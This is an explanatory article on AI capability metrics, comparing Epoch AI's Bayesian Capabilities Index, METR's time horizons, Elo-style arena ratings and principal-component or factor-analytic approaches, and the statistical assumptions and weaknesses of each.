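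The likelihood is a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities that lie between 0 and 1. Each benchmark *b* has its own noise level *σ*<sub>*b*</sub>, which is the standard deviation of scores around an expected score of 50%. For an expected score *μ*, the standard deviation is

2*σ*<sub>*b*</sub> × √(*μ*(1 − *μ*))

If the noise level is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation is 10 points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. This is more realistic than least squares, which penalizes a 5-point miss equally anywhere on the scale. A model expected to score 99% will rarely get 94%, but one expected to score 50% could easily get 45%.

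The new method also estimates each benchmark's noise level from the data and gives scores from noisier benchmarks less weight, whereas least squares weighted all scores equally. A benchmark gets a high noise level if its scores scatter widely around its curve, perhaps because different testers use different software.

The priors for capability and difficulty are flat between −50 and 50, so they have little effect on the results. (These raw numbers are on a scale with an average difficulty of 0 and a typical slope of 1, which is different from the WinoGrande units of the 2025 paper.) The priors for slope and noise are hierarchical: how much slopes and noise levels usually vary is estimated from all the benchmarks together. A benchmark with only a handful of scores therefore gets a slope close to the typical one unless those scores are strong evidence for a different slope, while the prior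 has little effect on a benchmark with many scores.

There is no simple formula for the resulting probabilities, so Epoch AI estimates them by drawing thousands of samples. Each sample is a complete set of plausible capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels. A standard run has four chains of 1,000 samples each, and Epoch AI repeats it with more samples if checks show that the chains have not converged to the same result.

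### Why the anchors have no uncertainty

Epoch AI converts each draw to the ECI scale separately, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet always scores 130 and GPT-5 always scores 150. A model's published ECI is its average over all the draws. The 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the draws, so if the assumptions are right, there is a 90% probability that it contains the model's true value.

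Here are three invented draws, with two further models, X and Y:

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (raw) | GPT-5 (raw) | X (raw) | Y (raw) | ECI of X | ECI of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 160.0 | 158.0 |
| Draw 2 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 162.5 | 160.0 |
| Draw 3 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 155.0 | 153.3 |

In the second draw, for example, the two anchors are 0.8 raw units apart, so each raw unit equals 25 ECI points. X is 1.3 raw units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its ECI score is 162.5.

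GPT-5's ECI is 150 in every draw, but its capability is still uncertain, with raw values between 1.9 and 2.1. The conversion moves the uncertainty about the anchors into the other models' intervals, which show where those models stand relative to the anchors. In the table, X has the same raw capability in the second and third draws, but its ECI differs by 7.5 points because the anchors moved. The effect is larger for models further from the anchors, so it matters most for very old models and for new models well above GPT-5.

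The table also shows that overlapping intervals do not settle which model is better. X ranges from 155 to 162.5 and Y from 153.3 to 160, but X is ahead in all three draws. With thousands of draws, the share in which X is ahead gives the probability that X is the more capable model.

Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, written with Emilia Álvarez, gives two advantages of switching to a Bayesian model, which are better uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. Uncertainty was hard to interpret in the 2025 paper. Ho and colleagues drew each error bar by moving a capability away from its best value until the total error had grown by 5%, but the data give no reason to choose 5% as the threshold. The public index already had 90% intervals before November 2026, so the improvement is that the assumptions now justify the intervals better.

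In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162, according to the publication list on Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page. At that time, the interval was nearly 3 points wide for o1, a much older model, and 5 points for o1-mini. A two-point lead alone is therefore weak evidence that one model is more capable than another.

### Scores near 0% and 100%

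The Bayesian version also has a stricter rule for including models. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ* from before the change, results on any four benchmarks were enough. A model that scored 98% on four easy tests would have qualified, although those scores show little more than that its ability is well above the tests' difficulty. Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count, including those outside that range. The rule should make the estimates steadier, but a much stronger model can't enter the index until there are at least four benchmarks hard enough to keep its scores within the range.

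The beta distribution cannot produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI changes a score of 100% to 99.9% and a score of 0% to 0.1%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that this choice affects the index.

The way a perfect score is recorded can affect a model's estimated capability. Suppose a model gets 100% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 and a noise level of 10 percentage points. The capability that best fits this score is about 17 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty if we record it as 99%, about 21 points above if we record it as 99.9%, and about 23 if we record it as 99.99%. The model's other scores will reduce the effect, since at least four of them must lie between 10% and 90%. But the newest models are the most likely to get perfect scores, and they determine where a trend line ends.

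### Whole benchmarks in place of single questions

Epoch AI uses one percentage score per model and benchmark instead of answers to individual questions. This lets it include many more benchmarks, from easy old ones to hard new ones, and so cover a longer period. In mid-2026 it was using 41 benchmarks. It leaves out tests with Elo ratings because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. Epoch AI also applies the same method to subsets of the benchmarks to publish separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

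The drawback is that results depend on how people group questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty essentially doubles its weight.

Suppose a model gets 60% on a coding benchmark and 80% on a mathematics benchmark, both with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Ignoring the penalty, least squares chooses the capability that predicts 70% on each, which is 0.85. If the coding benchmark's makers instead publish it as two separate halves, and the model gets 60% on both, the best prediction drops to 67% and the capability to 0.69. One raw unit equals 24 ECI points, so the model loses almost 4 points even though it gave the same answers to the same questions. The split would not affect the result if the method used individual questions.

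The Bayesian version also treats the two halves as independent evidence, so it would probably give the model a narrower interval than the data justify. This problem can arise in practice because someone has to decide what counts as one benchmark. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, for instance, lists science subsets of GPQA as separate benchmarks.

The 2025 method also gives benchmarks of different sizes the same weight. MMLU has thousands of questions and FrontierMath a few hundred, but a score on either is a single data point. This is defensible if the aim is to cover many kinds of task, since otherwise a few huge multiple-choice tests would dominate the index. But it is still a judgment about what general capability should mean, which can't be settled from the data.

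The other problem is that even if every question follows a logistic curve exactly, the average over questions of different difficulty generally does not. For example, half the questions in a benchmark might have a difficulty of −3 and the other half a difficulty of 3, all with a slope of 1. A model with an ability of 0 solves nearly all the easy questions and almost none of the hard ones, so it scores 50%. Models slightly above or below 0 get nearly the same score, because no questions have a difficulty near 0.

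A single logistic curve with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 0.36 matches this benchmark's average score at capabilities of −3, 0 and 3. In between and beyond, it is misleading:

| True capability | Average score | Capability inferred from the single curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 55% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 6 | 98% | 10 |

If capability rose from 0 to 3 in one year and from 3 to 6 in the next, progress would be steady. Someone who inferred capability from this benchmark alone would estimate a rise of 3 and then 7, and would conclude that the pace of progress had more than doubled.

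This is an extreme case. When difficulties follow a bell curve, the average stays close to a logistic curve but has a gentler slope. For questions with a slope of 1 and difficulties with a standard deviation of 2, the benchmark's slope is about 0.6. A benchmark's slope therefore means something somewhat different from a question's. A gentle slope may come from individual questions that separate strong from weak models poorly, but it may equally come from a wide range of difficulties, which is how Ho and colleagues interpret it.

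Benchmark makers can choose how widely question difficulty varies. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off for a test of 1,000 questions. A test whose questions all have about the same difficulty measures models near that level precisely but gives little information about others. Varying the difficulty widely makes the test useful over a much wider range, but leaves few questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

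Ho and colleagues would like to collect question-level results for many good benchmarks and adapt the method to use them. That would solve the splitting problem and remove the need to assume one curve for a whole benchmark. But it would exclude any benchmark with only average scores available, and the index needs a wide range of benchmarks to compare models released years apart.

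## What other single scales are there, and what does each assume?

The ECI infers a benchmark's difficulty from the scores of the models it ranks, and it takes its unit from two of those models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, instead measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes people. LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, rates a model by how often it beats other models. Researchers who use principal components don't estimate difficulty.

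### Human working time as difficulty

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, at which a model succeeds half the time. In a January post on the measure's limits, METR (2026) says people often misread it as how long the AI itself works.

The version METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly software work, which take people from a few seconds to about 30 hours. METR typically times about four software engineers on each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) For the 29% of tasks with no usable times, METR used an expert's estimate. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, usually eight, and passes or fails each attempt.

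The chance that a model succeeds at a task of length *t* is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

This is the two-parameter curve, with ln *t*, the logarithm of human time, replacing difficulty and ln *h* replacing capability. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

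Suppose a model has a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, which is close to what METR found for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Length of task for a human | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour 11 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/*β*</sup>, or 1 hour 11 minutes here. A second model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 1 would have an 80% horizon of 2 hours, so it would be behind the first model at 50% but ahead of it at 80%.

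Human times are known before any AI attempts the tasks, so METR can fit each model separately. A new model therefore can't change the horizon of an old one, as it can with the ECI. There is also no need for anchors, because the unit comes from the clock. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call this approach capability anchoring and point to an older example, the Lexile scale for reading. The price is that every task needs a human time, whereas the ECI can take in any benchmark with a percentage score. (When the ECI was launched, five of its points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*.)

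### How much the horizon depends on the curve

In March 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model it had tested. shash42 (2025) points out in *How to game the METR plot* that the model succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours. It also failed every task between two and four hours, and those failures pulled the whole fitted curve down. The horizon is read from that curve, so it can differ from the task length at which the model's actual success rate passes 50%.

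Alexander Barry examined such effects in a March 2026 note for METR, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the main example because it was closest to the limit of the tasks. Oddly, he found that counting all the model's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, which is better than it really did, lowers its horizon from 12 hours to 9.

This happens because METR chooses the curve that makes the observed results most probable, a method that heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% counts ten times as much as a failure at 50%. Models do sometimes fail very easy tasks, so the fitted curve has a gentle slope that allows for some failures on short tasks. The same slope also applies to long tasks, where there are few results to correct it. For example, a curve that passes through 70% at 4 hours reaches 50% at 9.3 hours if its slope is 1,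 but only at 16.4 hours if its slope is 0.6.

METR had made a mistake that flattened the curves further. Until 3 March 2026, its software applied a penalty to large slopes, similar to the penalty in the 2025 version of the ECI. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Here is what happens to the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 under other choices that Barry tried:

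| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard curve | 11 h 59 min |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Standard curve, corrected for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Standard curve, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

The shared slope predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any of the alternatives, including METR's own curve. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds noise that outweighs the benefit. Similarly, Truong and colleagues found that giving each question its own slope did not improve on the Rasch model.

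METR has never published the private tasks. Most of the 40% fall without the public tasks came from a handful of them in which the model had to optimise something, and Claude Opus 4.6 was good at that kind of work in general. I find this explanation plausible, and it shows that a few tasks can change the result a lot. The fall might also suggest that the model had seen the public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign of memorised answers.

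Errors in task lengths are harder to deal with. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates, since a task can be in that group either because it is long or because its recorded time is too high. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models. The correction in the table comes from adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizon changes, and extrapolating back to no noise. It is very rough, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

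Most of these variations stay within METR's published confidence intervals, which often run from half to twice the estimate. METR computes those intervals by repeating the fit on random resamples of the tasks and attempts. Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

The growth rate is more stable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles but the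 time between doublings stays the same. An error that grows with task length, however, would also make the doubling time wrong. This would happen if, for instance, METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, because the recorded times for those tasks would be too short by a larger factor. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Changing the definition of the horizon has a much larger effect on how fast it grows. People also fail long tasks more often than short ones, so the horizon could be defined as the task length up to which an AI is more reliable than a person. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* finds that this horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

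Both can be true because the new horizon lies where the AI's success curve crosses the human one. If the AI's curve has a slope of 0.6 and the human curve a slope of 0.4, each doubling of the AI's 50% horizon moves the crossing point by 0.6 / (0.6 − 0.4) = 3 doublings. The closer the two slopes are, the faster the crossing point moves, and if they are equal there is no crossing point. The 1.9-month figure therefore depends heavily on the difference between two estimated slopes, which is unreliable because slopes are usually measured badly.

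### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They kept one slope for all the models, but replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that never falls as human time increases. In a second version, each task also has its own difficulty, which may lie above or below the curve.

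They found that difficulty rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. A task that takes a person 20 minutes was about as hard for the models as one that takes 3 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the bend was real by dividing the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. Both of their versions did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from models released around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The methods gave almost the same curves for the strongest models, so the bend matters more for the history of the trend than for its latest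 points.

Their second version also estimates each AI model's ability from all its results, without converting it into minutes. When they rescaled these abilities to fit METR's scale, the results matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to be, in practice, a chart of IRT ability with time labels on the axis. Those labels are accurate where the straight line holds but misleading in the flat stretch.

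Nobody knows whether the line stays straight for tasks longer than 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason it should, and human time may predict difficulty much less well in other fields. They cite METR's own finding that human time was only weakly related to AI success on questions about videos.

### When the tasks run out

A horizon can in principle be any length, but METR can estimate it well only if there are enough tasks both shorter and longer than it. In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and put its horizon at 16 hours or more, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were longer than 16 hours, according to Tokenfeed's *the benchmarks have blinked first*. Beyond that length, the result depended almost entirely on the assumed curve.

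METR's next major update came on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Besides the time horizon, the update includes a second index, called MCI, with its own modelling method. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it also adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and more open-ended ones. In one of these, AI models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

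Such tasks fit badly into the time-horizon formula, which needs a pass or a fail for every attempt and a human time for every task. It is easy to check whether a program runs, but when the task is to design a useful test, someone has to set a threshold for passing. A stricter threshold makes the same task longer for people and harder for AI. A composite index does not need human times, which may be why such indices are spreading. Anthropic also has an internal version of the ECI, called the AECI, which METR analysed in the same month, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

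### Ratings from head-to-head comparisons

Arpad Elo designed his rating system for chess players, who have no fixed test to take but play each other often. LMArena applies the same idea to AI. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. LMArena then chooses the ratings that best fit the votes.

If model A has rating *R*<sub>A</sub> and model B has rating *R*<sub>B</sub>, the predicted chance that A wins is

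*P* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−(*R*<sub>A</sub> − *R*<sub>B</sub>)/400</sup>)

This is the Rasch formula with an opponent in place of a question. The only other difference is the unit. An extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so one unit of log-odds is about 174 points.

Suppose A wins 640 of 1,000 comparisons with B. The odds are 640 to 360, and 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(640/360) is 100, so A's rating should be 100 points higher than B's. If B also beats C by 640 to 360, A should be 200 points above C and beat it 76% of the time. This holds even if A and C have never been compared, just as Uma did not need to answer all four questions. If they are compared and A wins only 70% of the time, no set of ratings fits all three results exactly, and the best-fitting ratings depend on how often each pair has been compared.

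The zero is arbitrary, as it is on an IRT scale. Two websites with separate models and voters could each give their best model 1,500 points, and the scores wouldn't show which model is better.

A rating gap also doesn't show how hard the requests were. A 100-point gap may separate two models that can do nearly everything visitors ask, because one writes more clearly, or two models that fail most requests. We could not predict from the ratings alone whether either pair would score near 0% or near 100% on a difficult mathematics test.

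Even the gap between the same two models depends on what people ask. Suppose A always wins on difficult requests, while on easy ones both models do equally well and voters choose at random:

| Share of difficult requests | A's win rate | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 35 points |
| 28% | 64% | 100 points |
| 56% | 78% | 220 points |

If visitors start asking harder questions, A's lead can more than double without any change in either model. Once both models answer nearly every request perfectly, or well enough that visitors can't see the difference, the votes approach 50–50 and the gap shrinks towards zero. The rating has no maximum, but it can keep rising only while voters recognise better answers. Chess doesn't have this problem, since the rules decide the winner however strong the players are.

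Elo-type ratings are well suited to choosing between currently available models, if the votes come from people with similar needs. They are less suited to measuring trends over several years, because the voters and their requests change, and the ratings cannot separate those changes from progress in the models.

### The direction in which models differ most

Principal component analysis is a much older statistical method for summarising many columns of numbers in a few. It starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It then looks for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models:

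score = *w*<sub>1</sub>(*s*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) + *w*<sub>2</sub>(*s*<sub>2</sub> − *m*<sub>2</sub>) + …

Here *s* is the model's percentage on a benchmark, *m* is the average of all models on that benchmark, and *w* is the benchmark's weight. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always produce more variation. The result is the first principal component. If strong models tend to do well on every benchmark, all its weights are positive and it can serve as a capability score.

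Unlike a plain average, this method takes the weights from the data, but they also depend on whether we rescale the scores first. Suppose the models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on one benchmark and 5 on another, with a correlation of 0.8. Without rescaling, the weights are 0.98 and 0.20, so the first benchmark dominates. If we rescale both benchmarks to have the same standard deviation, as is common, both weights become 0.71.

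Rescaling can reverse a ranking. Suppose model X is 10 points above average on the first benchmark and average on the second, while model Y is average on the first and 5 points above average on the second. Without rescaling, X leads Y by 9.8 to 1.0, but with rescaling, Y leads X by 0.71 to 0.35.

Saturation causes trouble with or without rescaling. When most models score close to 100% on a benchmark, its scores vary little, so without rescaling it has almost no weight, though that seems reasonable. Rescaling makes the remaining differences, many of which may be luck, count as much as those on any other test.

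The best-known use of the method for language models is *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024). They wanted to predict what larger models could do without training them. They extracted a few principal components from the results of roughly a hundred public models on standard benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K. Within a family of models trained in the same way at different sizes, the first component rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. They then used an S-shaped curve to predict scores on other tasks from the components.

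This also let them express a model's capability in a unit from outside the benchmarks, the compute that a reference family, such as Llama 2, would need to reach the same level. METR's method uses human time in the same way and has the same weakness. The conversion to compute is reliable only in the range that the reference family covers.

Most of those benchmarks are now saturated, and the method is hard to extend to new ones. Its standard form requires a score for every model on every benchmark, so researchers must estimate any that are missing. That is manageable when only a few are missing, but in the data Ho and colleagues collected for the ECI, four fifths of the scores were missing, largely because hardly anyone runs old models on new benchmarks or new models on old ones. The ECI doesn't require estimates of the missing scores. A principal component also stops rising once every score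 reaches 100%, as a plain average does.

| Scale | Data | Source of difficulty | Unit | Near the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Percentages on about 40 benchmarks | Estimated from the models' scores | One twentieth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 | No maximum, but new models need harder benchmarks before they can be placed |
| METR's time horizon | Passes and fails on tasks that people have also done or estimated | Human working time | Minutes and hours, usually compared in doublings | No maximum, but the assumed curve decides the result once few tasks are longer than the horizon |
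| Elo-type ratings | Votes between pairs of answers | None for the requests; the opponent's strength takes its place | 400 points for a tenfold increase in the odds of winning | No maximum, but gaps shrink when voters can't tell good answers apart |
| First principal component | A full table of benchmark percentages | None; weights come from how much scores vary | Percentage points or standard deviations among the models analysed | Stops when every benchmark reaches 100% |

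## Can one number describe what a model can do?

The ECI, the time horizon, Elo ratings and the first principal component all describe a model with a single number. Under the ECI formula, a model with a higher capability should do better on every benchmark, whether the subject is mathematics, programming or photographs. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this can't be exactly right, and say they chose one dimension because it was the simplest thing to try. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extremes. In one, every benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability. In the other, a single ability accounts for everything that benchmarks have in common. Real scores are much closer to the second extreme, but different ways of measuring how close don't fully agree.

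### How well one number predicts scores

The most direct test is to compare each actual score with the one the formula predicts. If one number is enough, the differences, called residuals, should look like random noise.

A common summary is R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. In the 2025 paper behind the ECI, the average R² was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. If the scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 25 points, predicting the average score for every model would typically be off by 25 points. With an R² of 0.71, the typical error falls to about 13 points, and with 0.81 to about 11.

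These figures seem to come from scores that were also used in the fit, which flatters the method a little. But when Ho and colleagues held scores back and predicted them, the R² was 0.86 over all benchmarks together. (It is higher partly because the formula gets credit for knowing that GSM8K is easier than FrontierMath.)

Epoch AI also compared 17 benchmarks with each other. The median rank correlation between pairs was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

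Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates pushes such correlations up. Suppose two skills are unrelated among models released in the same year, each with a standard deviation of 1, and both rise by 2 units a year. Across four years of models, the correlation between them is 0.83. A high correlation may therefore show only that newer models are better at both skills, and someone choosing between two models from the same month would learn little about one skill from the other.

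### Residuals that depend on the developer

Some residuals follow a clear pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicts, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, where models work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for images.

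In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham used principal component analysis to look for such patterns across many benchmarks. The first component captured about half the variation in scores and gave similar positive weights to a wide range of benchmarks, so it works as a general capability score. The second gave positive weights to simulated office work and operating a desktop computer, and negative weights to video questions, visual physics puzzles and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Burnham first described it as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision… and also bad at math?", and a colleague then identified the pattern as Claude. The five models with the highest values on this second component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

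The second component was only borderline significant compared with random data. Burnham also filled gaps in the table using the five most similar models, which may have made models from the same developer look more alike than they are. But the pattern fits what Anthropic is known to focus on, and later data support it.

Those data come from Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the first two keep the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimate each model's capability using only the benchmarks in one domain. A model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics as we would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of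 Claude have been above their general ECI on software and below it on mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general ECI.

The general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add some to calculate a Cyber ECI. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the version of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026 was about 7 months ahead of the trend on that scale, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. A jump like this can easily go undetected in a general index if few of its benchmarks test the relevant skill.

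The domain indices can't show whether models have improved faster at mathematics than at software over several years. If the log-odds of success rise by 2 a year on mathematics benchmarks and by 1 a year on all others, the general fit can account for this by making the mathematics slopes twice as steep. The Math ECI then uses those slopes, which cancels out the faster growth.

### How many factors are there?

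Factor analysis is similar to principal component analysis, but it sets aside the variation that is specific to a single test. A factor is a hidden quantity that several tests share. Researchers have found very different numbers of factors in language models' scores.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) both found one factor, but both used data from Artificial Analysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Zhu reports that, in earlier work, Ilić and Gignac found one general factor and Burnell and colleagues found three. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found five, although the first was far larger than the rest. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) argues for a finer set of skills and identifies eight.

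| Study | Number of tests | Number of factors |
|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 10 | 1 |
| Zhu | 12 | 1 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 12 | 1 |
| Kearns | 19 | 5 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 27 | 3 |
| *From Benchmarks to Skills* | 44 | 8 |

The studies with more tests tend to find more factors. This is not surprising, because a skill can appear as a factor only if several tests measure it, and a set of ten broad benchmarks is unlikely to include three on, say, spatial reasoning. The *ADELE technical blog* says that factor analysis requires tests covering most aspects of intelligence, and that psychologists needed decades to develop such a set for people.

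The studies also use different rules for deciding which factors are real. Zhu used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variation than the corresponding factor in random data. This test makes it very hard to find a second factor when the first is dominant. With 12 standardised benchmarks, the total variation is 12 units, and the first component explained 9.53 of them, or 79%. The second explained 0.91 and would have needed 1.57 to count, which is almost two thirds of the 2.47 units left after the first.

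Zhu therefore added a test in which he hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors. On the four benchmarks that imitate paid work, the average explained 77% of the variation and the three factors explained 81%. The factors also did better on seven of the eight other benchmarks. They had this advantage with linear prediction methods, which worked best, but the average did better with methods based on decision trees. The data do seem to have more than one dimension, but the extra dimensions add little to the predictions.

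*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reaches a similar result for a much larger table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. It finds that the table is effectively rank 2, meaning that two numbers per model and two per benchmark can reproduce its main structure.

### A version with four skills

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's rebuild of the ECI gives each model four skill scores instead of one, and each benchmark a weight for each skill. A high score on one skill can make up for a low score on another. The lab named the skills by looking at the benchmarks whose weights were most concentrated on a single skill: fluid intelligence (mainly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering.

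The four-skill version predicted held-out scores far better than a single index fitted to the same data. But those data included people, who find abstract puzzles easy and PhD-level science questions hard, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can reproduce both patterns, so the improvement is weaker evidence that we need four numbers to compare AI models with each other.

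Estimating four skills is also much harder than estimating one. A model with 3 in coding and 1 in mathematics can also be described as having an average of 2 and a lean of 1 towards coding, and the scores alone may not show which description to use. Only 6% of the table of scores was filled, and repeated runs of the calculation at first produced different sets of axes. To get one set, the researchers had to add two assumptions. They required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every skill, and they assumed that each new release in a model family is probably better than the last, with a larger improvement if more time has passed. The second assumption is reasonable, but it builds some growth over time into the method, which the ECI avoids doing.

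Even then, four of the ten runs found a second solution that used the same axes and fit the scores equally well. It put the human groups an average of 2.7 units lower on agentic capabilities and shifted 18 older or smaller models, but the best models hardly moved. In the first solution, the best models had only just reached the level of skilled generalists on agentic work in August 2026, while in the second they were close to passing every human group. Using more skills gives a more detailed description, but with so few scores, part of the result depends on which solution the computer finds.

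### A property of intelligence, or of how labs train models?

Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test because both are meant to capture a broad ability useful for many tasks. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about what such a number means. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and proposed that a single general factor, now called *g*, explained this.

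Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same pattern can arise without a general factor. Suppose people have 100 unrelated elementary abilities and each test draws on a random 60 of them. Two tests will share 36 abilities on average, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. Factor analysis would find a strong general factor, although nothing in the person corresponds to it. Both accounts predict correlations between test scores, so those correlations can't be used to tell which account is right.

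Burnham describes the same two possibilities for AI. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately. But customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all the abilities at once, and benchmark scores would look much the same as in a deep world.

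One AI model may have a hundred times as many parameters as another, a difference with no equivalent among people, and larger models usually do better on most tasks. Kearns studied 19 reasoning tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard and found a dominant factor that explained 72% of the variation the tests had in common. Model size alone accounted for almost half the variation in models' scores on this factor (R² = 0.47). After Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation between the tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains part of the factor but much of it remains.

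Kearns's preferred model, which includes size and converts the scores to log-odds, has no dominant factor, since the two largest explain 41% and 36%. Kearns attributes this to separating size from capability. But a version that used log-odds without size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the lack of a dominant factor is probably due mostly to the conversion. When Zhu converted scores to log-odds, the first factor's share rose instead, from 75% to 92%. The size of the general factor depends on the data and the method, so it would be a mistake to treat any of these percentages as a fact about intelligence.

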